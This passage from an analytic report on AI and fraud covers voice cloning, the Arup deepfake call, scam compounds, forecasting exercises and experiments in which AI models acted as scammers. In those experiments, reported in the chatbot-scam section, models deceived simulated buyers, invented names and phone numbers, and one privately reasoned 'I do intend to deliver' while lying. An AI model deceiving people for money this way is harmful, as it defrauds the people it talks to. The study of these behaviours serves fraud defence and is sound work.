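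The evidence is better where investigators have recordings or suspects. The New Hampshire call shows that cloned voices can be sent out in bulk. In June 2025, Indian investigators arrested the alleged leader of Royal Tiger, a robocall gang. Murray and colleagues report allegations that the gang used voice cloning to impersonate government officials, but these are unproven and don't involve impersonating relatives. Voice cloning in family-emergency calls is plausible and cheap, but most of the evidence for it is still what victims remember hearing.

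Executive impersonation leaves more evidence, since companies keep emails and payment records. In 2019 the head of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier after a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, concluded that the caller had used voice software. The victim had recognised his boss's slight accent and the melody of his voice, so the evidence here also rests partly on recognition.

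### The Hong Kong video call

In the best-known case, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email in January 2024 about a confidential transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video conference where the finance chief and several colleagues seemed to be present, though everyone else on the call was fake. The employee sent about HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, and discovered the fraud after contacting head office.

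Hong Kong police announced the case in February without naming the company or reporting any arrests. Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim and said its computer systems had not been compromised. According to the police, the fraudsters had prepared the fake participants from video available online. The supposed colleagues gave instructions but did not hold a real conversation. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) notes that the fraudsters then continued through messages, and mentions no attempt by the employee to check the request through another channel before paying.

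The case involved recorded video, so it does not show that criminals can replace faces live, although it is often cited as proof. Better evidence comes from Hong Kong, where police arrested 27 people in October 2024 over a romance fraud worth about $46 million. The accused allegedly changed their faces during video calls. The FBI also describes job applicants whose lip movements did not match their voices in online interviews. Reported losses in AI-related employment complaints were $12.6 million in 2025, although many of these applicants seemed to want access to company networks rather than money.

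Deepfakes have also passed automated identity checks. When the Hong Kong police announced the Arup fraud, they said that criminals had used deepfakes at least 20 times to fool facial recognition by imitating the owners of eight lost identity cards. The criminals had used the cards to apply for 90 loans and open 54 bank accounts. Live face checks are therefore less reliable than they were, but deepfakes don't affect checks of the signed chip in a passport.

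Ashraf cites an analysis of earlier studies which found that people identified deepfakes correctly about 55.5 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Phoning the supposed boss back on a known number works however good the imitation is. Ashraf expects offenders to try to intercept these calls as more people make them, though intercepting a call would be harder than making a video.

### Cheaper calls and more convincing ones

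Internet calling helps offenders who need to reach millions of people, while voice cloning raises the chance of success against a target the offender has already chosen. The two do not combine easily. The defendants who earned 14 cents a call would have spent about seven times their takings if they had paid $1 to clone a relative's voice for every person they called.

The calculation is different when one victim may pay thousands. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a caller abroad spends $20 of labour finding and phoning each grandparent. One in 200 pays, and the caller keeps $6,000 after paying someone to collect the money. Each call brings in $30 on average, a profit of $10. If a $1 voice clone doubles the success rate, each call brings in $60 and costs $21, so the profit rises to $39.

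The number of victims may stay the same. If the collectors can make only ten pick-ups a week, the caller needs 1,000 calls instead of 2,000, and weekly profit rises from $20,000 to $39,000, while losses reported to the police would not change. In the earlier phishing example, better emails saved the gang nothing because ordinary ones were already cheap. Calling chosen people takes labour, so a higher success rate raises profit even when pick-ups are limited.

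These results depend on how much a cloned voice raises the success rate. That increase cannot be estimated from complaint figures, which leave out most of the people who hung up. It may be small where a crying stranger already convinces people.

For a family-emergency call, an offender who can clone voices still has to know who is related to whom, get the right phone number and have a recording of the relative. The equivalent details are easier to find for companies, because many publish the names of their senior staff and post videos of them speaking. A company can also send far more money than a grandparent, so targeted cloning should pay best against firms that let one employee approve a large transfer.

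Reaching people is getting harder because phone companies label or block suspicious calls and many people ignore numbers they do not recognise. Someone also has to collect the money. In 2025 the FBI received about 725 complaints about scams in which couriers collected cash or gold, with losses of $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. Couriers have to appear in person, which exposes them to arrest. In June 2025 a judge sentenced a New Jersey man to more than six years in prison for collecting cash and gold from older people whom callers abroad had deceived by posing as government agents.

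## Low-value scams after chatbots could hold the conversation

A scammer who asks a stranger for money has to respond to whatever the stranger says. Until recently only a person could do that, so scams built on conversation needed paid or forced labour, which usually limited their scale. Chatbots can now hold a short conversation for a cent or two, a side effect of making them useful for customer service and everyday questions. That could make scams that bring in only $35 at a time worth running. Experiments show that chatbots can hold these conversations, but there is little evidence so far that criminals have replaced human scammers with them.

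### People held in scam compounds

Criminal groups in Southeast Asia get much of their labour by trafficking people into scam compounds, guarded sites where workers message strangers abroad. The UN human rights office's *A Wicked Problem* (2026) estimates that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in these operations. Earlier estimates, reported by UN Geneva, were at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia. The estimates cover different areas, so they do not show whether the workforce has grown. Compounds buy and sell workers, and soon replace those freed in raids.

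Pay in scam compounds varies widely. UN News' *Southeast Asia* quotes a worker from a raided Philippine compound who received no salary and ran up debts for food. In BusinessWorld's *Inside Southeast Asia’s scam compounds* (2026), a trafficked worker estimated that 40 per cent of the people in his compound worked there willingly, for about $5,000 a month.

Published figures allow only a rough estimate of the labour cost per victim. IJM's *Forced Scamming*, from an anti-trafficking charity, quotes an estimate that each worker earns the employer $300 to $400 a day. OHCHR cites a value of $43.8 billion a year for the industry in the Mekong region, which comes to $400 a day for each of the 300,000 workers. The two figures agree, but one may have been derived from the other. The average cryptocurrency payment to a scam was $2,764 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud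 Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. At $400 a day, a worker needs about a week to bring that in. A willing worker's wages for that week are about $1,200, so a $70 scam would not cover half a day. A forced worker costs the employer only food, housing and guards.

Most of this labour goes into friendly conversation. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting, where the scammer spends weeks befriending the victim and then recommends a fake investment. In one Myanmar operation of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff made first contact or built trust. The other 13 per cent included the managers who took over when it was time to ask for money. Workers dropped people who had little money or kept expressing doubts, which is roughly the best strategy in Herley's model of advance-fee fraud when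 staff time is scarce.

### Two early tests of automated scammers

Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a voice and a web browser and had it attempt five phone scams, such as emptying a bank account. They ran each scam five times, with a person playing a victim who believed everything. The software succeeded in nine of 25 attempts (36 per cent), and the rate for individual scams ranged from 20 to 60 per cent. Many attempts failed because the software misheard a username or password.

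A successful call cost less than $0.75 on average. Including failed calls, each success cost around $2 if the failures cost about as much. The test did not cover persuasion, which is the purpose of most scam labour. The test is now mainly of historical interest, as an early sign that software could handle the mechanical steps of a scam while talking.

Gressel and colleagues tested the trust-building stage by asking volunteers recruited around a university to chat by text with two partners for a week, supposedly for a study of online relationships. One partner was a person and the other was a chatbot posing as one. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers who finished, 46 per cent (about ten) installed it for the chatbot and 18 per cent (about four) for the person. The volunteers also reported trusting the chatbot more, a difference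 unlikely to be due to chance.

The percentages are an imperfect comparison between chatbots and scammers. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so they may have been less skilled than experienced scammers. They recommended a puzzle app while the chatbot recommended a productivity app, and some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app. The volunteers had also agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot can keep up a friendship for a week without being found out, but weaker evidence that it does so better than a criminal would.

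### Ten models and a free patio set

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) more recently tested a much smaller scam, in which a seller on an online marketplace offers free furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance, and never delivers. Squire had ten current models play the seller and ask for $70, or $35 in advance and $35 on delivery if the buyer hesitated. The instructions never called it a scam, and Squire used no jailbreak.

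The same model also played the buyer, as one of four characters who all wanted the furniture. The *credulous* buyer needed only to know where to send the money. The *progressive* buyer also wanted a delivery date and stable terms. The *cautious* buyer disliked paying in advance but would accept some reassurance, such as a split payment. The *guarded* buyer would not pay without some sign that the seller was a real, traceable person. Each model held 30 conversations with each character, for a total of 1,200.

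The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or 61 per cent. In 196, the seller refused the task or warned the buyer. In the other 1,004, which the models played through, the buyer paid 73 per cent of the time, typically by the third exchange. In those conversations, the first three characters paid 87 to 92 per cent of the time and the guarded buyer 21 per cent.

The table excludes five inconclusive conversations. "Conceded" means the seller stayed in the role but agreed to be paid on delivery, so the buyer risked nothing.

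| Model | Refused | Warned the buyer | Conceded | Buyer left | Buyer paid | Guarded buyers who paid, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 4 | 88 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Muse Spark | 0 | 55 | 1 | 6 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 41 | 0 | 78 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 17 | 89 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 0 | 29 | 1 | 90 | 0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 26 | 92 | 3 |
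| Kimi K3 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 99 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 102 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 104 | 15 |

Opus and DeepSeek refused at similar rates, but buyers paid Opus only about a quarter as often. Opus usually turned the scam into an honest sale. Sonnet and GPT did so only when a guarded buyer insisted, and otherwise took the money. Muse, from Meta, was the model most likely to warn the buyer. In 35 of its conversations, the buyer considered whether the warning was an attack on the buyer's own instructions, because developers train models to distrust text that tries to redirect them. The models that won over guarded buyers invented names and phone numbers, so a name or number given in a chat doesn't protect buyers.

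The seller recognised a possible scam in 472 conversations, and the buyer still paid in 133 of them. In one conversation, Sonnet wrote "I do intend to deliver" in its private reasoning, although it had no furniture to deliver.

We can infer little about real buyers from these percentages. Squire's instructions listed what would persuade each character, so the high success rates mainly show that the sellers offered what was listed. Because the same model played both sides, we also can't separate the seller's skill from the buyer's gullibility. Sonnet's failure with guarded buyers, for example, could mean that Sonnet is a restrained seller or a stubborn buyer. Testing all ten sellers against the same buyer model would separate the two, but Squire has not yet done this. The seller suspected a test in 90 conversations, which may have made some models look safer than they are.

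Squire works for F-Secure, a security company with a commercial interest in scams, but has released the prompts and transcripts for others to check. A person labelled 100 conversations without seeing the automatic labels, and the two sets of labels agreed on the outcome in 92.

### What 2.5 cents leaves out

The 1,200 conversations cost $18.12 in computing, or about 2.5 cents per payment. A real offender would pay only for the seller's side, which cost under half a cent per payment for four of the models and about 13 cents for Opus. Even at 2.5 cents, the $35 advance is 1,400 times the computing cost and the $70 fee is 2,800 times that cost.

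But Squire's test began with an interested buyer's first message and ended with a promise to pay. An offender also needs a marketplace account, a listing that survives moderation, and payment accounts that can receive money from strangers and pass it on. Meta said it had banned more than 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025 (Ang, 2025, *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia’s scam complexes*). Compound workers told Gressel and colleagues that the identities used to set up social media and dating profiles often cost $70 to $100 each, as much as the whole delivery fee.

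In the false-positive model, a scammer who answers everyone breaks even when the share of people who pay equals the cost of a conversation divided by the fee. Squire's conversations cost about 1.5 cents each. A ten-minute chat would cost about $2.33 if handled by a willing compound worker earning $5,000 a month and working 12 hours every day. The table uses the $35 advance, a $70 account, and an invented figure for how many conversations an account lasts before the platform closes it.

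| | Labour or computing only | With an account that lasts 100 conversations | With an account that lasts 20 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid worker | 1 in 15 must pay | 1 in 12 | 1 in 6 |
| Chatbot | 1 in 2,300 must pay | 1 in 49 | 1 in 10 |

If computing were the only expense, the chatbot could profit from a population with about 150 times fewer willing victims than the worker needs. Once accounts cost 70 cents per conversation, that advantage falls to about fourfold, and with short-lived accounts it is less than twofold. The main constraint has shifted from holding conversations to staying on the platform. Payment accounts would raise the cost again.

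The four simulated buyers also all wanted the furniture and would pay for delivery. Many real people who ask about a free table would offer to collect it or lose interest, and some would report the listing.

### Who would gain from cheap conversation

Under Herley's model, cheap replies should make smaller payments worth pursuing and absurd openings less useful, but account closures could keep those openings useful. If one sceptic in 50 reports the scammer and the platform then closes a $70 account, each sceptic costs the scammer $1.40 on average, more than 90 times the price of the conversation. An absurd opening that sceptics ignore would then protect the account instead of the scammer's time. Absurd openings should therefore disappear only where reports have little effect.

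The limited field evidence is inconclusive. Compounds open with ordinary messages, such as a text apparently sent to a wrong number, then screen targets by asking about their work and family. They did this when humans still wrote the replies, so a believable opening is not a sign of automation. Some romance scammers on the criminal forums discussed earlier used chatbots to keep more conversations going, as the model predicts.

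The average payment has moved the other way, at least in cryptocurrency, where it rose by 253 per cent in 2025. Tiny scams could still have grown, because victims usually pay marketplace delivery fees by bank transfer or payment app, which cryptocurrency records do not cover. Some small scams also grew without any conversation, so a chatbot would add little to them. In 2025, for example, a ready-made phishing kit called Lighthouse helped criminals send American drivers fake toll notices by text message.

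The compounds have adopted chatbots mainly to help their existing workers. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 onwards, and all of them said workers used ChatGPT daily, chiefly to translate, polish and draft replies. Insiders said some first contact was automated, but none described software running the whole trust-building stage. They said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for API access to a model.

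That seems to conflict with the 2.5-cent figure, but Squire's buyers usually paid by the third exchange, while a romance scam involves weeks of messages and a growing history for the model to process. Prices have probably also fallen since the interviews. Compounds have already paid for buildings, guards and bribes, and keeping an unpaid worker adds little cost. A chatbot would therefore save them little, just as the new tool saved the professional forger in the earlier receipt example only a dollar. A lone offender would save much more, so new low-value scams are more likely to come from outside the compounds. None of these studies counts lone offenders.

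Ling Li, a researcher who worked on the romance-baiting study, told Ang that models may eventually replace workers in the later stages too. She fears that foreign governments will lose interest in the compounds once fewer of their citizens are trafficked there. Stephanie Baroud, an analyst at Interpol, doubts that trafficking will end, because the networks could use their routes for other purposes. Signs of recruitment continued in 2026. OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* describes efforts to find workers from Europe and North America.

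### Chainalysis and the AI vendors

The most widely repeated evidence that AI raises scammers' income comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026) compared scams that had sent cryptocurrency to Chinese sellers of AI tools with scams with no visible payments of this kind.

| | Linked to AI vendors | No visible link |
|---|---|---|
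| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 |

Burns Koven, who heads the company's cyber threat intelligence, told the US Senate that AI was letting scammers manage more victims at once and making the larger scams more persuasive. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* claimed that staffing had limited how many people a network could work at once, and that AI had removed that limit.

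The comparison cannot support either conclusion, because the scammers chose which group they were in. A large, well-organised gang is more likely to buy specialist software, whether or not the software helps. Burns Koven's other results suggest that this selection effect is large. By the same kind of comparison, scams that used phishing kits were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as ordinary ones, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. Buying accounts is unlikely to multiply a gang's income 238 times. The difference probably arises because the buyers are serious operations rather than hobbyists.

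The comparison could also understate the real difference, because a gang that paid for ChatGPT by card would fall into the "no visible link" group. The vendors sold face-swapping software and deepfake tools as well as language models, so the figures do not isolate the effect of chatbot conversation. Daily revenue and daily transfers both rose about ninefold, as one would expect if the linked scams received more payments rather than larger ones, though the table mixes medians and averages.

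A better test would follow the same operations before and after their first purchase from an AI vendor, and compare them with similar operations that made no such purchase. Chainalysis may have the payment records to do this. The company also sells an AI fraud-detection service, Alterya. Burns Koven recommended it to the senators and asked Congress to encourage agencies to use such tools.

### Software that plays the victim

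Scambaiters waste scammers' time on purpose. Models that can play a scammer can also play a victim, so defenders can now do this at scale. But prolonging a conversation with an automated scammer costs its operator only a few cents, and it costs the baiter about the same.

Automated baiting can still hurt scammers if it exposes the accounts that receive the money. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between automated scammers and automated baiters. The scammer watches the conversation for signs that the other party is fake, and decides whether to continue, probe or leave. The baiter tries to keep the conversation going until the scammer reveals a *mule account*, a bank account through which criminals pass stolen money. Defenders can then report the account so that the bank closes it. A more suspicious scammer loses fewer accounts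 but abandons more real victims.

In simulations, scamming became unprofitable once baiters made up more than a certain share of the people the scammer spoke to. When both sides improved at the same pace, the defenders gained the advantage. These results depend on the values chosen for the model, and no one has yet shown the same effect on real gangs.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one real respondent in 100 pays, that one baiter in five gets an account closed, and that replacing the account costs the scammer $100. A scam that takes $35 from each victim starts to lose money when about one conversation in 58 is with a baiter. One that takes $2,764 can still make money when more than half of its conversations are with baiters. Baiting is therefore a much greater threat to the small scams that cheap conversation makes possible than to romance-baiting.

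Scammers running small scams also reveal their payment accounts sooner. In Squire's test, a payment counted only after the seller had said where to send it, and the typical payment came by the third exchange, so a baiter would not have to keep up the act for long. But these scammers are harder to reach. Compounds message strangers, so defenders can wait for them with a list of phone numbers. A fake furniture seller waits for buyers to make contact, and a baiter cannot tell in advance which free listings are fake. It would have to write to honest sellers as well, who would waste time answering fake buyers.

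## How earlier forecasts of technology-driven crime turned out

The seven cases are easier to explain than they would have been to predict. Several groups have tried to predict such crimes, so we can check what they got right. A complete forecast has four parts: which technology will become common, which crime will follow, who will commit it, and by what date.

In 1985, a US National Research Council committee warned about casual counterfeiters. It was right about the technology, the crime and the offenders, and only a few years early. The committee was studying one crime in detail, and groups that tried to cover crime in general have done less well.

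### Three crime harvests forecast in 1998

In the winter of 1998–99, Grundy and colleagues predicted that the euro, the Year 2000 bug and digital television would cause crime harvests. They were reviewing the effects on crime of the British government's Foresight programme, which studied future technologies. They also interviewed experts and extrapolated trends from the British Crime Survey, in which people describe crimes they have suffered.

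One forecast was that the euro would bring a harvest for criminals "unless very carefully managed". Euro notes entered circulation in January 2002. Around 2005, counterfeits were less than half as common among euro notes as among British pound notes, so counterfeiting brought no obvious harvest. That comparison does not cover confidence tricks played on people during the changeover. The "unless" condition also makes the forecast hard to disprove, because the absence of a harvest could be attributed to careful management.

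The Year 2000 bug was a flaw in computers that stored years as two digits and might misread 2000 as 1900. Grundy and colleagues observed that fraudsters were already selling false fixes, and forecast that saboteurs would exploit the date because everyone would blame the bug for any breakdown on 1 January 2000. Few systems failed that day, so saboteurs had little cover.

They thought a distinctive digital television aerial would show thieves that a house had desirable equipment inside. This is plausible, but an aerial marks out a house only while few houses have one, and Britain finished switching to digital television in 2012. A count of receivers stolen between the forecast and 2012 would show whether thieves used the aerials. Official crime statistics would not provide that count, because they record new crimes under old categories. Grundy and colleagues gave the example of early computer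 hackers, whom prosecutors charged with the unlawful abstraction of electricity.

### A panel looking 20 years ahead

The Foresight programme's Crime Prevention Panel looked about 20 years ahead. According to *Crime, Technology and the Future* (Davis and Pease, 2000), it worked with businesses, universities and government. The panel believed that crime would always be either acquisitive, such as theft and fraud, or expressive, such as violence and vandalism. It expected individualism, information technology and globalisation to influence future crime.

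The 20 years are now over, and spam networks and foreign robocallers fit the last two expectations. But many other outcomes would have fit them too, so the panel's statements are hard to credit as forecasts. The panel's advice was more specific. Ekblom reports that it recommended designing products to resist crime from the start, with wider "attack testing" as a key part of this. The British insurers' laboratory at Thatcham already tested new cars this way.

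### The Home Office asks 48 experts

*The future of netcrime now* (Morris, 2004), a British Home Office report, used the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s for military questions. Experts answer questionnaires anonymously, see what the others wrote, and respond again. Morris chose it because there were few figures to extrapolate. Most British laws define an offence without mentioning how the offender committed it, so official statistics rarely showed whether a computer was involved.

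Morris invited 73 people, and 48 completed the first questionnaire. About a third worked in information technology security, and others came from the police, universities, government and fraud prevention. He considered inviting hackers and software pirates but could not see how to verify their competence or keep the study confidential, so the panel had to guess how offenders think.

The study's 2,500 comments produced a list of 101 criminal threats. The experts then rated how serious each would be in three to five years compared with the present, from 1 (highly significant) to 5 (insignificant). Morris did not define these terms. About 55 per cent of the ratings were "highly significant" or "significant", 40 per cent were "no change", and only 5 per cent were less significant than that. Because the experts expected nearly every threat to stay the same or grow, their ratings gave officials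 little help in deciding which to prioritise.

Among fraud threats, false identity documents worried the panel most, with a rating of 1.71, though only 14 people rated them. The panel had in mind identification systems such as smart cards. OnlyFake later sold pictures of passports for online checks. The panel was therefore right about the general type of crime, but OnlyFake used a different technology and came well after the period the panel was considering.

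Morris made a narrower forecast that did better. He wrote that payment cards with chips and PINs would not reduce *card-not-present* fraud, in which offenders use stolen card details online or by phone, because the chip protected against stolen and cloned cards, whereas an online thief needs only the details. Such fraud kept rising in Britain for several years after shops began to require PINs. Like the best explanations in the earlier cases, his reasoning depends on which step of the fraud had become harder.

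The study's main weakness was its timing. The experts answered questions about the next two to five years, and the survey ended in February 2003, but the Home Office didn't publish the results until December 2004, when the nearest part of that period had passed. Some of the threats that looked new in the first round reached technical journals, and even the courts, while the survey was still running, so part of the panel's apparent foresight was an accurate account of what was already happening.

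### AI forecasts from 2018 and 2019

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues looked up to five years ahead and argued that AI would expand existing threats by reducing the human labour needed to carry them out. Labour costs fell roughly on schedule, since by 2024 software could research phishing targets for a few cents each. The expansion is less certain, because novices on criminal forums gained little from chatbots.

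University College London's *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020) announced the results of a two-day workshop held in February 2019. The organisers wanted policymakers to act before new crime harvests. The workshop brought together 14 academics, ten people from the public sector and seven from companies to consider AI crime up to 15 years ahead.

Small groups rated about twenty possible crimes on harm to victims, profit to criminals, how achievable the crime was and how hard it would be to stop. The organisers combined the ratings as follows:

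threat = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of stopping) and (harm + profit)

A crime needed to be both feasible and damaging to score highly. Each group placed its crimes on a bell-shaped grid, with one space at each extreme and four in the middle, so one crime had to take the top space even if none was dangerous. The results rank the crimes by how much the delegates feared them, but not by how likely they thought each one was, so nobody can score them as probabilities.

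The workshop ranked imitating people in audio and video first. One example from the delegates was a criminal posing as a couple's child on a video call to get money. Criminals have since used cloned voices and faces in frauds, so the workshop was right about the technology and the type of crime. But the organisers thought individuals would be easier targets than institutions. The best-documented case is the theft from the engineering firm Arup. In the FBI's 2025 figures, companies lost about six times as much to AI-related email fraud as families lost to AI-related distress calls. Companies may be better at noticing and reporting the use of AI, but the figures do not support the organisers' expectation.

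The news may have influenced the ratings. During the workshop, the press reported on an AI text generator that its makers considered too dangerous to release, and the organisers thought this highlighted how achievable AI-written fake news was. They acknowledged that public anxiety about elections and disinformation had shaped the rankings.

### A $100 billion threshold

The latest exercise, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is also a Delphi study. Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in three rounds from September to November 2025. Each expert rated only those of the 24 risks they said they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. Of the 272, 93 said they knew about fraud. Fraud was not among the five risks the experts considered most severe.

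The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. The experts gave each of the 24 risks, including fraud, at least a 5 per cent chance of reaching that level even if governments and companies took sensible precautions. Americans reported less than $1 billion in losses to AI-related fraud to the FBI in 2025. Worldwide losses must be much higher, and money was only one of ten kinds of harm on the scale, so the estimate is not absurd. But financial losses would have to rise greatly to justify it on their own.

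The experts may also have been answering different questions. One wrote that AI financial scams already exceeded "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", a figure that was not on the scale. Saeri and colleagues had raised the threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. Another expert imagined a fraudster tricking someone with access to a power grid or water system, which could lead to disaster in a very different way from many small thefts.

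Saeri and colleagues warn that their panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasting. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be unusually worried.

Even so, this forecast will be easier to score than the Home Office's, because it has a deadline and a defined scale, and the data are public. It should be possible to check the part about money in 2030, if people can agree on which frauds count as AI-enabled.

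The ratings of economic sectors are a more doubtful guide to fraud. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts considered finance and insurance highly vulnerable to fraud. They rated hotels, restaurants and similar businesses lower across all the risks, in keeping with how little AI these businesses use. But restaurants can lose money to AI-enabled fraud without using AI themselves, as the refund claims against British restaurants showed.

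### Where receipts and refund photographs were missing

The 2019 workshop did not rank false expense receipts or generated pictures of damaged goods, although the British Retail Consortium, which represents shops, took part. Its list did include "forgery", but that meant fake art and music, and the delegates considered it the least worrying crime on the list. They doubted that AI could produce physical objects good enough for a gallery or auction house. Six years later, AI-generated forgeries were fooling people who had never expected to see a physical object.

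The 12 fraud threats that Morris discussed do not include either crime. The closest is fraud by employees, which shared ninth place, but the panel was thinking of people who break into a payroll or purchasing system, not people who submit an ordinary claim. The 2025 study's definition of fraud gives plagiarism, impersonation and humiliating images as examples.

Fake receipts were a known problem, and Felson and Clarke had advised employers on false expense claims as early as 1998. Accountants or shopkeepers may well have foreseen that image generators would make receipts easier to fake, but the exercises meant to warn governments about future crime did not include this possibility.

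Fake receipts would probably have ranked near the bottom under the workshop's formula anyway. Suppose a group had rated them, on a scale from −3 to 3, as 3 for achievability, 1 for difficulty of stopping, −3 for harm and −2 for profit. The first two ratings add up to 4 and the last two to −5, and the combined score is the smaller total, −5. That ranking might be reasonable for a government, since the sums AppZen detected were small. A finance department would rank fake receipts differently, because its own money is at risk and it can act against them.

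### Warnings that prevent what they predict

This table gives a rough score for each forecast. Several scores are matters of judgement because the forecasters did not say what would count as success.

| Forecast | Technology | Crime | Offender | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copiers and banknotes, 1985 | Right | Right | Right | A few years early |
| The euro, 1998–99 | Right | Not visible in counterfeit notes | Not stated | Not stated |
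| Year 2000 bug, 1998–99 | Few failures | Little opportunity | Saboteurs; unconfirmed | Fixed date |
| Digital television, 1998–99 | Right | Unknown | Burglars; unconfirmed | Not stated |
| Foresight panel, 2000 | Right in general terms | Too vague | Too vague | About 20 years |
| Home Office panel, 2002–03 | Mostly right | Often already under way | Little detail | Partly past on publication |
| *Malicious Use*, 2018 | Right | Partly right | Few new offenders so far | Roughly right |
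| AI crime workshop, 2019 | Right on imitation | Right on imitation | Individuals overrated as targets | Open until 2034 |
| AI risk panel, 2025 | Open | Open | Not stated | Open until 2030 |

Forecasters did best at predicting the technology, perhaps because they could see most of these tools in development. They often did not say who would offend or when.

The table also undervalues good warnings. Grundy and colleagues wrote that in the best case a prediction turns out wrong because people heeded it and prevented the harm. By that standard, the Year 2000 warnings may have been very successful, since companies and governments spent years repairing their computers. But the warnings may also have exaggerated the danger. Either explanation is consistent with how little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

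The counterfeiting forecast, by contrast, had time to come true because the government was slow to redesign the notes. Scoring forecasts only by whether they came true would therefore favor warnings that people ignored.

One way around this is to compare places that acted with places that did not. If a country that made few repairs also had few computer failures that January, the Year 2000 bug was probably less dangerous than the warnings suggested. Another way is to forecast the outcome both with and without a response. Saeri and colleagues asked experts for both forecasts, and the expected severity of all 24 risks was lower with sensible precautions. They deliberately left the precautions vague, so the experts may have imagined different ones, and it will be hard to tell in 2030 which of the two scenarios occurred.

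### Ekblom's questions for a new product

Ekblom proposes asking the same questions about every new product, service or policy, instead of asking experts which crimes they expect. The questions come from his list of 11 immediate causes of crime, which covers both the offender and the situation. They are meant to help people "think thief", or look at a product as an offender would. The table applies five of the questions to image generators that can write legible text.

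| Question | Answer for fake expense receipts |
|---|---|
| Does it give people resources for crime? | Yes: a convincing document without any design skill |
| Does it make the risk and effort seem low, or reduce shame? | Probably: the tool is one that people use every day |
| Does it channel people into situations where they could offend? | No: employees already file claims |
| Does it weaken those who would prevent the crime? | Yes: a clerk can no longer rely on how a receipt looks |
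| Does it help offenders hide their traces? | Hardly: the claim still carries the employee's name |

The answers would have justified a warning in March 2025, and they show where the employer still had an advantage. The questions are easy to answer once someone has thought of receipts, but they don't lead anyone to that idea. They also don't cover how many people could use the opportunity or whether it would be profitable.

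In *How to police the future*, Ekblom (2005) describes an attempt to deal with the first problem. Scientists, engineers, police and social scientists used a version of the framework, called Misdeeds and Security, to review new technologies for a committee on police science. Ekblom also wanted to recruit scientists and designers as "scouts" who would watch for crime risks in their own fields. Expense clerks and crab sellers would have been good scouts for image generators.

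More scouts would also raise more false alarms. Ekblom points out that these cost something, as surprises do. A false alarm can lead a company to delay a useful product or put honest customers through pointless checks, and a surprise leaves it paying for the fraud while it builds a defence. If A is the cost of acting on a warning, L the loss that acting would prevent, and q the share of warnings that prove correct, acting pays when

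q > A / L

Suppose, with invented figures, that scouts review 200 innovations, of which four will lead to serious fraud. They flag three of the four, but also a quarter of the 196 harmless ones, so only three of their 52 warnings, or about 6 per cent, are correct. Acting on every warning is worthwhile only if the loss each correct one could prevent is more than about 17 times the cost of acting on a warning. A phone call to a few finance departments would easily meet that condition, but redesigning a product or making every customer return a damaged item often would not.

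## What the cases have in common and where they differ

An organisation that cannot act on every warning needs a way to tell dangerous capability gains from harmless ones. The seven cases suggest several rules for this, but each has exceptions. The table briefly answers the five questions for each case.

| Case | Which cost fell | For whom | What stayed costly | How the verifier responded | Substitution or expansion |
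|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance-fee letters by email | Entry cost and cost per attempt | Anyone near an internet café | Answering people who never pay | Spam filters; a public that knew the story | Probably expansion; no count of offenders |
| Banknotes and cheques from home printers | Entry cost | People without printing skills | Passing notes one by one; less for cheques | New note designs; faster cheque data | Notes: many new offenders, little more money. Cheques: some growth |
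| Generated expense receipts | Entry cost and cost per attempt | Employees who file claims | Matching a payment record | Image detectors; company cards | New method; more small claims likely |
| Generated pictures for refunds, insurance and identity checks | Cost per attempt | Customers and policyholders | A live face, a chip, a mechanic's inspection | Video calls, returns, shared records | Unknown |
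| Phishing and code from chatbots | Cost of a tailored email; some programming | Experienced offenders more than novices | Cash-out; spotting mistakes | Guardrails on the models | Mostly existing offenders, on forum evidence |
| Internet calls and cloned voices | Cost per call; clones may raise the chance of success | Callers abroad | Getting an answer; collecting the money | Signed and blocked calls; calling back | Calls: expansion. Voices: unknown |
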